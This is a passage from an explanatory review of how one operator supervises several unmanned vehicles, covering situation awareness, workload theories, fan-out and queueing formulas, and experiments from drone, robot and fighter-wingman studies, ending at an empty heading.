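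An experiment closer to the operator's job suggests that awareness and workload are related but separate. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, tested people operating unmanned vehicles in a space station inspection task. Overall, awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. But 30% of the participants showed no correlation between awareness and either of two workload measures, and another 50% showed a correlation with only one. A questionnaire that subtracts demand from awareness therefore builds in a relation that many of these participants did not show.

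### How strongly is awareness related to performance?

The most direct test of the theory is whether people who score higher on awareness also do the job better. *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash et al., 2021) is a meta-analysis of 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that performance rises exactly in line with awareness.

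Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which here is about 7%. If both scores follow a bell curve, an operator with above-average awareness has about a 58% chance of also performing above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

Individual correlations also vary widely around the average, and Bakdash and colleagues estimate that they could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. The 58% chance becomes about 70% at the top of that range and 45% at the bottom, where the more aware operators would do slightly worse. The researchers could not explain most of this variation, so a designer can't predict how strongly awareness and performance will correlate in a new task. They conclude that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the major theories may need revision.

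Endsley's meta-analysis of 243 studies had reached a much more favourable conclusion, finding average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, traced the difference to her method of averaging, which included only positive correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so.

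This selection almost guarantees a high average. Bakdash and colleagues re-examined 38 of the same papers, half of which had 24 participants or fewer. With 24 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant on the test Endsley used, and about 0.27 to count as nearly significant, so weaker results from a study of that size could not enter the average. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in the 38 papers, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Even that may be too high, because they also found 139 results reported without figures, typically described only as not significant.

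Endsley also gave each paper a score for whether awareness predicted performance, and one significant result was enough for full marks. Suppose the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants. A single test then has a 41% chance of being significant. If the study makes three independent tests, the chance that at least one is significant is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ = 0.79.

A paper that makes more comparisons is therefore more likely to get full marks, even if awareness predicts performance no better. According to Bakdash and colleagues, Endsley used the same kind of scoring for sensitivity, meaning how often a measure detects a difference that researchers expected. So both sensitivity figures, 94% for SAGAT in studies that used it as intended and 64% for SPAM, are probably too high, though SAGAT may still be the more sensitive of the two.

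### What the defenders reply

Endsley justified selecting results by arguing that not all awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. This is reasonable, since knowing A's battery level won't help an operator recognise a person in C's video, and a correlation between the two would be weak evidence about the theory. Averaging many such pairs would make awareness look less useful than it is. But she used the results to decide which pairs were relevant. In a fair test, researchers would name the relevant pairs before collecting data, for example by predicting that knowledge of battery levels will reduce the number of unfinished areas.

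Also, in her theory, awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. This fits Wickens's distinction between knowing and deciding. It also fits Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, in which the level of automation that gave operators the best understanding also led them to destroy more targets by mistake. But this defence is compatible with almost any positive correlation between awareness and performance. It would be more convincing if the theory specified how strong the relation should be in a given task.

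Poor measurement could be hiding a stronger relation. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the awareness test × reliability of the performance measure).

If the awareness test has a reliability of 0.5, which is within the range found for SAGAT with nursing students, and the performance measure is perfectly reliable, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.26. The link between awareness and performance may therefore be stronger than the measured correlation, but a designer still has to work with the tests that exist.

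Automation may also weaken the relation between awareness and performance. If all four aircraft are following good plans, the search will go well even if the operator has lost track of them, and awareness will matter only when something fails. In an experiment with one failure in an hour, researchers could find almost no correlation between awareness and overall performance, even if awareness determined how the operator handled the failure. They could check this by scoring performance separately for the minutes after each failure.

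A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), is somewhat more encouraging. It combined 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and found a moderate positive relation between awareness and task performance. Researchers often call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate, so this finding contradicts the earlier work less than it seems to.

Most designers want to know whether a display that raises awareness will also raise performance. These averages can't show that directly, because they are correlations across people, and skilled operators might score well on both measures even if the display had no effect on either. The best evidence would come from experiments that change the display, measure awareness with factual questions and record performance. Roldán and colleagues' virtual reality experiment did the first two, but its participants gave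 no commands, so there was no performance to measure.

A designer can still use awareness tests to find out what operators don't learn from a display. If most operators in a trial of the walker search can't say which aircraft will run out of battery first, the battery display needs work. The designer has to measure separately whether the new version leads them to finish more of the search area.

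## When does workload harm performance?

An operator can know what every aircraft needs and still be too busy to attend to it. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, Wickens distinguishes two regions of workload. Extra work uses up spare attention without affecting performance until the operator reaches capacity, after which performance on at least one task declines. Researchers sometimes call this boundary the "red line". In the walker search, an operator might handle three radio calls with no visible effect and then miss a sighting during the fourth. A workstation that does well in a quiet trial may therefore still fail when the workload is higher.

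Researchers have no single scale for identifying the point at which workload starts to harm performance. They also disagree about what mental capacity runs out when people do several things at once.

### Three theories of why tasks interfere

Suppose the operator is watching aircraft C's video, checking the map to see whether B has covered the next gully, and answering a rescue team on the radio.

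According to single-channel theory, people can work on only one task at a time. If reading a map takes 4 seconds and a call takes 10, the operator cannot watch the vehicles for 14 seconds. Switching quickly between the tasks spreads out this delay but does not shorten it. Milder versions of the theory apply the limit to only one part of the work, such as seeing fine detail or choosing a response.

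The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people have one pool of mental effort, which they can divide between tasks in any proportion. The operator can then do all three jobs at once as long as together they need no more effort than is available. If C flies over woodland and the video gets harder to search, the operator may reply more slowly on the radio. People can also increase the pool somewhat by trying harder.

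Neither theory gives the operator any reason to prefer a spoken message to a written one that is equally long and difficult. Wickens's multiple resource theory does. It holds that tasks interfere less if they differ in these ways:

- Stage: perceiving and thinking, or choosing and making a response.
- Code: spatial or verbal.
- Sense: sight or hearing.
- Visual channel: focal vision, which picks out detail, or ambient vision, which registers movement and orientation across the whole visual field.

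Wickens gives a simple way to score the interference between two tasks:

interference = demand of one task + demand of the other + number of the four features they share.

An automatic task has a demand of 0, an easy one 1 and a difficult one 2, so the total runs from 0 to 8. If searching the video is difficult and the operator's other tasks are easy, the scores are:

| Tasks done together | Combined demand | Shared features | Interference |
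|---|---|---|---|
| Searching video and reading the map | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Searching video and reading a message | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Searching video and hearing a message | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Reading the map and hearing a message | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The scores are only for comparing arrangements. They don't show whether a score of 4 is acceptable or which of the two tasks will suffer. In a driving simulator, a version of this model accounted for 98% of the variation in how drivers responded to hazards across nine conditions, but it predicted lane-keeping badly. Wickens attributes this to drivers protecting lane-keeping at the expense of other tasks, and to their ability to stay in lane using ambient vision, which that version left out.

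### Eighteen pilots and one aircraft

In *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, Wickens and Dixon (2002) collected data to compare the three theories. Eighteen licensed pilots, all students, each flew three simulated missions of 50 to 70 minutes. They flew to ten known targets and described the weapons there. They also looked for camouflaged bunkers on the way and watched four gauges for failures. The aircraft kept itself level at a fixed speed and height, so the pilots only had to steer it left or right.

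In one mission, all the information was on the screen. In another, the pilots heard their instructions and an alarm for each failure. In the third, they typed in each destination and an autopilot flew there.

With the autopilot, pilots spotted 90% of the bunkers. When they steered by hand, they spotted only 66% of the bunkers that came into view. They also drifted off course, so 28% of all the bunkers never came into view. (One passage of the report gives a "miss rate" of 62%, but its arithmetic shows that this is roughly the share they found.) Even very light steering therefore made pilots miss more bunkers. However, the autopilot never failed, so the pilots had no need to check it.

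In ordinary flight, pilots noticed more failures with the sound alarm and dealt with them sooner. This fits multiple resource theory, because they could listen while they looked. The alarm made no reliable difference while they were zooming in on a target and working out which side of a building the tanks were on. Wickens and Dixon think inspecting the target took up so much mental capacity that it no longer mattered which sense the alarm used. Inspecting a target and handling a failure together took at least as long as doing them separately, as single-channel theory predicts.

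The alarm also indirectly helped pilots detect bunkers. When all the information was on the screen, pilots detected about 50% of bunkers overall but only 17% of those that appeared just after a failure. The alarm eliminated this drop, apparently because pilots finished dealing with the failure five or six seconds sooner and returned to the video in time. An alarm can therefore improve visual search even when the operator does only one task at a time.

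Wickens and Dixon conclude that their data neither prove nor disprove any of the theories. They didn't record where the pilots looked, and someone who switches attention very quickly can seem to be doing two tasks at once.

### Adding a second aircraft

In a sharper follow-up test, *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003), pilots flew one aircraft and then two, each with its own workstation. The abstract mentions 24 pilots, but the methods and statistics indicate 36, with 12 each in the all-visual, sound and autopilot conditions. This time the best two in every group of six won small cash prizes.

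The pilots spotted these shares of the bunkers that came into view:

| Steering | One aircraft | Two aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 76% | 52% |
| Autopilot | 92% | 79% |

The autopilot helped more when there were two aircraft, but it didn't eliminate the loss in performance from adding the second one. An audible alarm helped pilots notice failures more than the autopilot did. With the alarm, they noticed failures in less than half the time, and a second aircraft made no reliable difference to how long they took. Without it, the second aircraft delayed them by about three seconds.

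With the alarm, pilots also noticed nearly all the failures that occurred while they were inspecting a target. Wickens and colleagues attribute this to the prizes and suggest that pilots in the earlier experiment tunnelled partly by choice. This is plausible, but every pilot in the second experiment could win a prize, so the evidence is a comparison between two experiments with different pilots. A direct test would offer prizes to only half of the pilots.

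Under strict single-channel theory, a second task has to wait for the first to finish, so it should wait one second longer for every second earlier it arrives. Wickens and colleagues found no such pattern. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the prediction holds only when the first tasks are equally long. A failure that arrives 50 seconds into a 60-second inspection waits 10 seconds, while one that arrives 5 seconds into a 10-second task waits only 5. Mixing long and short tasks can therefore hide the pattern, although the result was similar when they analyzed each pair of tasks separately.

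The alarm provides better evidence against the strict theory. With it, pilots inspected a target on one workstation and handled a failure on the other in less total time than the two tasks took separately, though there were too few cases for a statistical test. When everything was on the screen, doing both took longer than the two tasks took separately, probably because pilots lost time turning between workstations. A milder single-channel theory, in which the eyes are the bottleneck, can explain that.

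The idea of one shared pool fit the results for some tasks. Wickens and colleagues scored each task's difficulty and added up the scores. Across the six conditions, the totals correlated at 0.93 with how many bunkers pilots detected, but at only 0.18 with how quickly they noticed failures, because the scores ignored whether the pilots used their eyes or ears. The 0.93 correlation is based on six data points and on scores the researchers assigned themselves. Of the three theories, only multiple resource theory predicts the benefit of the alarm, so it is the most useful for deciding whether to show a message or speak it. Wickens and colleagues conclude that a complete model needs parts of all three.

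### Ways to measure workload

The most common measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how much effort and frustration it caused, and how well they think they did. In the full version, they also go through these six scales in pairs and choose which of the two contributed more to their workload. Scales chosen more often count for more in the total. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020) notes that such ratings are infrequent and that people tend to give too much weight to the most intense moment and the end of the task.

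A secondary task measures an operator's spare capacity during the work. For example, the operator might press a button whenever a tone sounds, and slower presses would suggest that the main task is taking up more capacity. But the tone can interrupt the main task, and if multiple resource theory is right, it is a poor test of visual overload. A flashing light would be more sensitive but would add to the visual load.

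Eye trackers record where people look, how long for, and how often they blink. One measure, visual entropy, describes how unpredictable the path of someone's gaze is:

visual entropy = −Σ p(x) Σ p(y after x) log₂ p(y after x).

Here p(x) is the share of looks that go to aircraft x, and p(y after x) is the chance that the next look goes to y. An operator who always checks A, B, C and D in that order scores 0. If the next look is equally likely to go to any of the other three aircraft, the score is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Planke and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that the operator is too busy to keep up a regular scan, but an operator who stares at one aircraft in an emergency would score low. *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (2017) links blinks to the kind of task as well as its difficulty, so they are ambiguous too.

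Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As work gets harder, slow theta waves tend to strengthen at the front and centre of the head, and slightly faster alpha waves tend to weaken at the back. Dividing theta strength by alpha strength gives an index that should rise with workload. The operator doesn't have to answer any questions, but blinks and movements can distort the index.

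### From three aircraft to more than six

Planke and colleagues compared several of these measures in a simulated wildfire search. Five aerospace students completed three ten-minute phases of increasing difficulty, starting with three aircraft and later supervising more than six. They found three aircraft manageable and more than six harder. Their average workload ratings rose from 2.9 to 5.9 to 7.8 across the phases, and their ratings of their own awareness fell, though the two kinds of rating overlap.

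The researchers also counted mouse clicks and kept a "task index" of neglected maintenance, such as low fuel or a poor radio link. The measures did not all distinguish the phases:

| Measure | Reliable rise from phase 1 to 2 | Reliable rise from phase 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload | Yes | Yes |
| Task index | Yes | Yes |
| EEG index | Yes | Yes |
| Visual entropy | Yes | No |
| Mouse clicks | Yes | No |

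Clicks probably levelled off because people can only click so fast. An operator with a steady click rate could therefore be comfortable or swamped.

The moment-by-moment correlation with the task index was 0.63 for the EEG index, 0.65 for visual entropy and 0.73 for an average of the two. Planke and colleagues take this as a reason to combine sensors. But some of the agreement may come from the number of aircraft rather than how hard people were working. Each aircraft can add up to six points to the task index, so the index's maximum rises from 18 with three aircraft to 42 with seven. The maximum visual entropy also rises, from 1 to about 2.6, because there are more places to look.

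The EEG index was higher on average while participants rested after the mission than while they supervised three aircraft, though the difference was not statistically reliable. Planke and colleagues suspect that participants did not rest properly, but the index may also have drifted upwards during the session. The phases always came in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more aircraft from the effect of time.

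These measures don't show that the main task suffered, because Planke and colleagues don't report how well participants found the fires. A rise in workload may only mean that people were using spare capacity. Ratings and performance can also move in different directions. Prevett's pilots flew most accurately with the cockpit view but found it harder than the map. To find out whether workload harms performance, a designer has to measure performance on the main task as well.

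### Long watches and sudden emergencies

Good automation can leave the operator with too little to do. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline a vigilance decrement, and Wickens and colleagues say it commonly begins within the first half hour of a watch.

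Wickens and Dixon's first experiment only partly fits this. When pilots steered by hand, their steering error was 55% to 61% greater in the second half of a mission than in the first, but they kept finding bunkers at about the same rate. They may have been tired, or decided to put more effort into monitoring. Their missions were also much busier than a long watch, with a bunker every few minutes. In the walker search, the operator might watch for hours without a real sighting.

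Researchers disagree about why vigilance declines. Some think a dull task lets the mind wander. Others think keeping watch is tiring, and people do tend to rate long watches as demanding on the NASA-TLX. Some extra work might help the operator in the hills stay alert if the problem is a wandering mind, but it would make things worse if the problem is fatigue.

Boredom doesn't depend only on the amount of work either. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list boredom among the dangers of too little automation, presumably because repetitive manual work is dull too. They also describe the idea of switching the automation off for part of every hour to keep the operator alert. In the search, the operator would then have to steer again, which is what made Wickens and Dixon's pilots miss bunkers.

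The greatest danger may come when a quiet period suddenly ends. Cummings and colleagues note that military operators often go from long periods of inactivity to short bursts of intense work. They have to take in a new situation just as information is arriving fastest. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and hundreds of alarms went off within a short time. The operators concentrated on several wrong explanations and ignored some information that didn't fit.

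Average workload hides such bursts. Suppose the operator in the hills uses 10% of their capacity for 58 minutes, and then C's autopilot fails and the work requires 150% for two minutes. The average for the hour is about 15%, which would seem to justify assigning more aircraft. To find out whether the operator can cope, a designer would have to stage the failure late in a long, quiet session and measure the operator's performance in the minutes that follow.

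### Does performance peak at a middling workload?

Many researchers draw the relation between workload and performance as an upside-down U, with performance poor when workload is very low or very high. The curve comes from experiments that Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908 on how the strength of electric shocks affected learning in mice. Later writers applied it to arousal, and Cummings and colleagues adapt it to workload. Arousal and workload are different, since a frightened operator may have little to do.

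Cummings and colleagues support the curve with an experiment in which people supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles. Performance was significantly worse with 16. They add that performance in air traffic control studies also declines beyond about 16 aircraft. This is good evidence that too much work harms performance, but it covers only the high-workload side of the curve. To show a peak, they would also need a condition with so little work that performance got worse. Planke and colleagues endorse the same curve, but their experiment has no such condition either.

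All these results fit equally well with a simpler relation, described by Wickens and colleagues, in which performance stays level until demand exceeds capacity and then falls. The vigilance decrement is the best reason to expect worse performance when workload is low, but it depends on how long the watch has lasted. An operator with almost nothing to do may perform perfectly for the first ten minutes and badly after two hours, even though the workload hasn't changed.

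A fair test would have people look for the same rare targets over several hours while doing little, moderate or heavy additional work. Without such a result, "moderate workload" is too vague to be a design goal. Designers can more safely aim to leave operators spare capacity for emergencies and limit the length of each watch.

### Fighter pilots with drone wingmen

The US Air Force faces a demanding version of this problem because it has ordered two types of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes a flight in which a fighter pilot gave one of these drones high-level instructions from the cockpit.

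On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, told a conference that operators in general already faced a "massive cognitive load" that was overwhelming them. He warned that linking CCA drones to everything else could result in "drowning people in the data" if the Air Force was not careful (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). This was a prediction, since the Air Force doesn't expect the drones to enter service until around the end of the decade, and Cropsey gave no measurements of pilots' workload.

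His remedy is to make the pilot's decisions simple and intuitive, the way a touchscreen makes a complex phone easy to use. Presenting less data would help if reading it overloads pilots, but it would help less if the hard part is deciding what to attack. The alarm in Wickens and Dixon's experiment similarly didn't help pilots who were absorbed in inspecting a target.

The controls also affect the pilot's workload. Trevithick reports that work has so far focused on tablet-like touchscreens in the cockpit. A touchscreen takes the pilot's eyes and a hand away from flying the fighter, while spoken commands would compete with the radio. A pilot in combat is also less free than a ground operator to put off one task while finishing another. Proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per fighter, and the Air Force has not made clear how many it expects one person to manage.

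## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Roboticists have tried to answer this question with a formula. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the estimated number of robots one person can operate at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without the operator's attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator must attend to a vehicle to restore acceptable performance.

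Suppose aircraft A can search a strip of hillside for 120 seconds before it needs a new one, and the operator takes 20 seconds to check A's progress and assign the next strip. A then takes up 20 seconds in every 140, or one seventh of the operator's time, so seven aircraft like A would take up all of it. In general,

share of the operator's time = IT ÷ (NT + IT)

fan-out = 1 ÷ share = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT/IT + 1.

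Here that is 120/20 + 1 = 7. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, get the same answer by counting. While aircraft A flies on its own for 120 seconds, the operator has time to attend to six others for 20 seconds each, for a total of seven aircraft including A.

An operator could supervise seven aircraft only by never resting and always turning to the right one at the right moment. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four aircraft like A would keep the operator busy 57% of the time and five would take up 71%, so a cautious designer would assign no more than four.

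The answer also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Crandall and colleagues point out that a higher standard shortens neglect time. If the operator wants to check each strip halfway through, neglect time falls to 60 seconds and fan-out to four aircraft. If A can circle for a minute at the end of a strip, neglect time rises to 180 seconds and fan-out to ten.

The formula assumes that the vehicles are identical and do independent jobs. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each vehicle can be left alone long enough for the operator to deal with the others. An average can hide a vehicle that needs attention too often. Suppose C is following a moving person and can be left for only 15 seconds, while A, B and D can each be left for 120. The average neglect time is 94 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 5.7, but the operator can't finish a 20-second job on another aircraft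 before C needs attention again.

### Racing robots through a maze

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. They first measured neglect time by giving robots random goals and timing how long each one made progress. This overestimated how long people left the robots alone. People redirected a robot early if they saw a dead end ahead, and they set it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with harder ones.

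Olsen and Wood therefore measured activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the formula is

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time.

If a robot keeps working while the operator deals with it, its activity time is NT + IT and the two formulas give the same result. If it stops, its activity time is only NT. In the example above, the operator would still have seven aircraft, but on average only six would be searching.

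In the main tests, eight people raced each other for cash prizes, each with 18 robots and ten targets. Earlier volunteers had received a flat payment, and some made little effort and used fewer robots than they could have. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, a second type bounced off obstacles, and a third planned a way around nearby ones. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at any moment.

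| Robot | Robots moving, dense maze | Robots moving, more open maze |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bouncing | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Planning | 5.1 | 9.1 |

All the robots had the same controls, so if the formula is right, interaction time should be the same for each type. Olsen and Wood estimated it by dividing activity time by the number of robots moving. The estimates were all between 2.7 and 3.4, with no statistically significant differences between types. Olsen and Wood took this as support for the formula.

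This is weaker support than it seems. Suppose someone gives a command every three seconds and each command keeps a robot moving for 15 seconds. On average, five robots will be moving, whatever the person does between commands. Dividing activity time by the average number of moving robots therefore always gives the average time between commands. The experiment shows that people gave commands about equally often with all three types of robot, but not how much of the time between commands they needed for each robot.

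A further test with robots of different speeds suggests that interaction time isn't fixed. People kept 4.4 slow bouncing robots moving, compared with an estimate of 3.5, and 1.6 fast ones, compared with an estimate of 2.5. Olsen and Wood think people with more robots spend longer monitoring them and switching between them. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, working out its situation, planning what it should do and giving the command. They expect the first two steps to take longer with more robots, and suspect that working out each robot's situation limits fan-out the most.

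In the walker search, if an interaction takes 20 seconds with one aircraft and 2 seconds longer for each additional aircraft, the limit falls from seven to five.

The speed test also shows that a high fan-out isn't always desirable. A slow robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so a designer can raise fan-out just by slowing the robots down. Multiplying the number of bouncing robots in motion by their speed gives about 13 for the slowest and 24 for the fastest, so people got nearly twice as much total movement from fewer, faster robots.

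### When vehicles have to wait

In practice, a vehicle that needs attention may not get it at once. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1.

If each aircraft in the example waits 20 seconds, fan-out falls from seven to 120/40 + 1 = 4.

Vehicles wait mainly because the operator is busy with another vehicle or has not noticed that they need help. The operator also takes time to work out what to do, but Cummings and Mitchell count that delay as part of interaction time.

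They measured these delays in a simulated strike mission with four aircraft, apparently the same one that Chen and colleagues review. Twelve people took part, three at each of four levels of automation. Each person completed a calm half-hour session with seven events that required a new plan, and a busy one with 13. Waits due to unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all delay in the calm session and 72% in the busy one.

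Including waiting time lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The drop was smallest for operators whose aircraft armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected. Operators did badly when the computer flagged upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. They kept trying to perfect the schedule and failed to notice aircraft that needed attention, and queues built up late in the session.

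The formula counts every second a vehicle waits as a second of the operator's time. This makes sense when the operator hasn't noticed a problem, because they could have been dealing with it, but it makes less sense when vehicles are queuing for help. If vehicle B waits 20 seconds while the operator helps vehicle A, the formula has already counted those seconds as A's interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction, but counting some time twice could make that limit too low. This probably matters little in their data, where queues accounted for a small part of the delay.

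How the researchers identified unnoticed problems is a bigger concern. They used mouse clicks and other simulation records, and assumed an operator was unaware of a problem if an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing. Someone who was studying the problem before clicking on the aircraft would have been counted as unaware of it. The experiment always used four aircraft, so it couldn't show whether people would have coped with the number the formula predicted. To test that, researchers would have to estimate the times in one set of sessions and then vary the number of aircraft in another.

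### Random demands

Even an operator who notices everything will keep some vehicles waiting, because several can need attention at once. The table shows how large this effect can be, using the standard queueing formula for one mechanic looking after several machines. It assumes that each aircraft flies for an average of 120 seconds before needing attention, which then takes an average of 20 seconds, and that both times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution).

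| Aircraft | Operator busy | Average wait before the operator starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 3 s |
| 4 | 53% | 11 s |
| 7 | 81% | 32 s |
| 10 | 96% | 69 s |

Seven aircraft would never wait if times were fixed and the rotation were perfect, but with random times they wait 32 seconds on average, even though the operator is idle almost a fifth of the time. There is also no sharp limit on the number of aircraft. Each one added makes them all wait longer, so the designer has to decide how much waiting is acceptable for the mission. Half a minute may not matter when an aircraft is searching a hillside, but it could matter a great deal when one is about to enter a helicopter's path.

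Real operators behave less regularly than this formula assumes, so researchers use simulations that step through a mission event by event. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, built one for teams of different vehicles. It accounts for how operators choose what to attend to and how aware they are of the situation. Nehme used it to identify design changes that would cut average waits by 30%. It also predicted that waits would get longer if the time needed to deal with different vehicles varied by more than 40%. Nehme then tried some of the recommended changes with real people and confirmed the benefit.

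Operators may also become slower to notice problems as they get busier, and the mechanic formula leaves this out. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, found this pattern among 74 people supervising a simulated mixed team. Including it in a simulation made the results match the data better and improved predictions for teams with a different mix of vehicles. Going from seven aircraft to ten in the table above would therefore probably add more than 37 seconds to the average wait.

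Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, rely more directly on recorded behaviour. Their model simulates how long the operator will take to choose a vehicle, which one they will choose, and how it will behave while they deal with it and afterwards. It draws each outcome at random from what happened in similar situations at a similar point in earlier missions. The method needs many recordings of people doing the job, so it is better suited to improving an existing workstation than to choosing the number of vehicles for a new one.

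### Fifteen aircraft or three

Porat and colleagues' studies of experienced military operators show how much the number depends on the job. Labelling each health reading and putting all the aircraft on one screen cut the time to check an aircraft from five minutes to two. The team then gave the same five operators more aircraft.

Performance stayed the same with ten aircraft. In the next version, four coloured symbols showed each aircraft's 12 readings, and the researchers gradually increased the number of aircraft to 20. Operators felt they were losing control when the 17th arrived. With just one symbol per aircraft, on the map, and an alert when an aircraft left its planned route, operators managed 15 to 17 aircraft and noticed route errors in five seconds on average, instead of three minutes.

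At two minutes per aircraft, checking all 15 would take half an hour. The operators can't have checked every aircraft often, so the figure of 15 mostly describes people responding to warnings.

The last version added graphs showing how each reading had changed over time. Operators could now find the source of a fault within five minutes in 95% of cases, compared with an average of 13 minutes before. But the number of aircraft they could supervise fell to ten, because they spent more time investigating faults, which they had barely been able to do with the earlier tools.

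The second study, on managing missions, had ten experienced operators. In the first part, they used either one or two aircraft to follow a vehicle through a simulated city. They controlled one camera at a time, and the second aircraft positioned itself automatically in relation to the first. Operators kept the camera system locked on the target 42% of the time with two aircraft and 31% with one, so the second aircraft helped with tracking rather than creating a separate task. Many operators used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close one.

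In the second part, each operator had three aircraft and three jobs: guarding a building with several entrances, tracking a suspicious vehicle and scanning a shoreline. Each session lasted only four minutes and contained eight events, no two at the same time. Seven of the ten operators gave up before the end, and the other three finished with only some success.

The four-minute test suggests that Porat and colleagues' limit of three aircraft is too high for most people if each aircraft has a separate job. A later study, in which eight operators used three aircraft to watch a single building, gives better support for that limit. The operators had extra tools, such as one that made a camera revisit a list of points automatically, and they missed only 3% of the vehicles that came and went. When other operators tried four aircraft, some ignored one of the videos.

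The walker search is more like the harder test because each aircraft has its own area of the hills. It is also slower, and the operator could leave each aircraft alone for longer if the software reliably marked possible sightings.

### Helicopter pilots and seven drones

Before an operator can help a vehicle, they have to find it on the map. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) measured how long this takes. Five military helicopter pilots, averaging 2,265 flight hours, gave drones tasks in a simulator, such as flying to a point or attacking a target. The number of drones gradually rose to seven. From time to time, the pilot received a message to look at a particular drone, and an eye tracker recorded how long their gaze took to reach it.

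| Drones | Responses | Median time to find the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s |

Shillig and colleagues expected pilots to keep track of five to seven drones. They conclude that the real limit is much lower because the times rose between two and three drones, but the data don't establish this. None of the differences was statistically significant, and pilots were faster with four drones than with three. The number of drones only went up, so practice may also have hidden some of the effect of adding them.

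Even a real difference of 0.3 seconds would barely affect fan-out if each interaction took 20 seconds. The recordings of where pilots looked are more informative. Pilots who knew where a drone was looked almost straight at it. Others looked first at the wrong drone, often the one they had dealt with most recently. Correcting that mistake takes a fraction of a second, but an operator who doesn't notice it could send an order to the wrong aircraft. The pilots weren't flying the helicopter during the experiment, so the results don't show how well they would keep track of the drones while flying.

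### One person and a hundred robots

In field trials for OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one person supervised a swarm of about 100 ground robots and small drones, far more than any of the limits above. Spending 20 seconds on each one in turn would have taken about 33 minutes.

The operator instead gave orders to groups, such as to surround a building, and software divided the work among the robots. If five groups of 20 robots each need one 20-second order, a round of orders takes 100 seconds. Fan-out is then the number of groups a person can direct, and the size of each group depends mainly on the software. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme explicitly exclude this arrangement from their simulation, which assumes the operator deals with vehicles individually.

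Group orders work best when the vehicles can replace one another. A swarm can lose several robots and still surround a building. In the walker search, an aircraft that stopped recording without alerting anyone would leave a valley unsearched, so the operator or the software would still have to check each aircraft. The swarm trials are therefore good evidence that one person can direct a large group towards a shared goal, but much weaker evidence that one person could supervise 100 separate flights.

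### Ratios and rules in 2026

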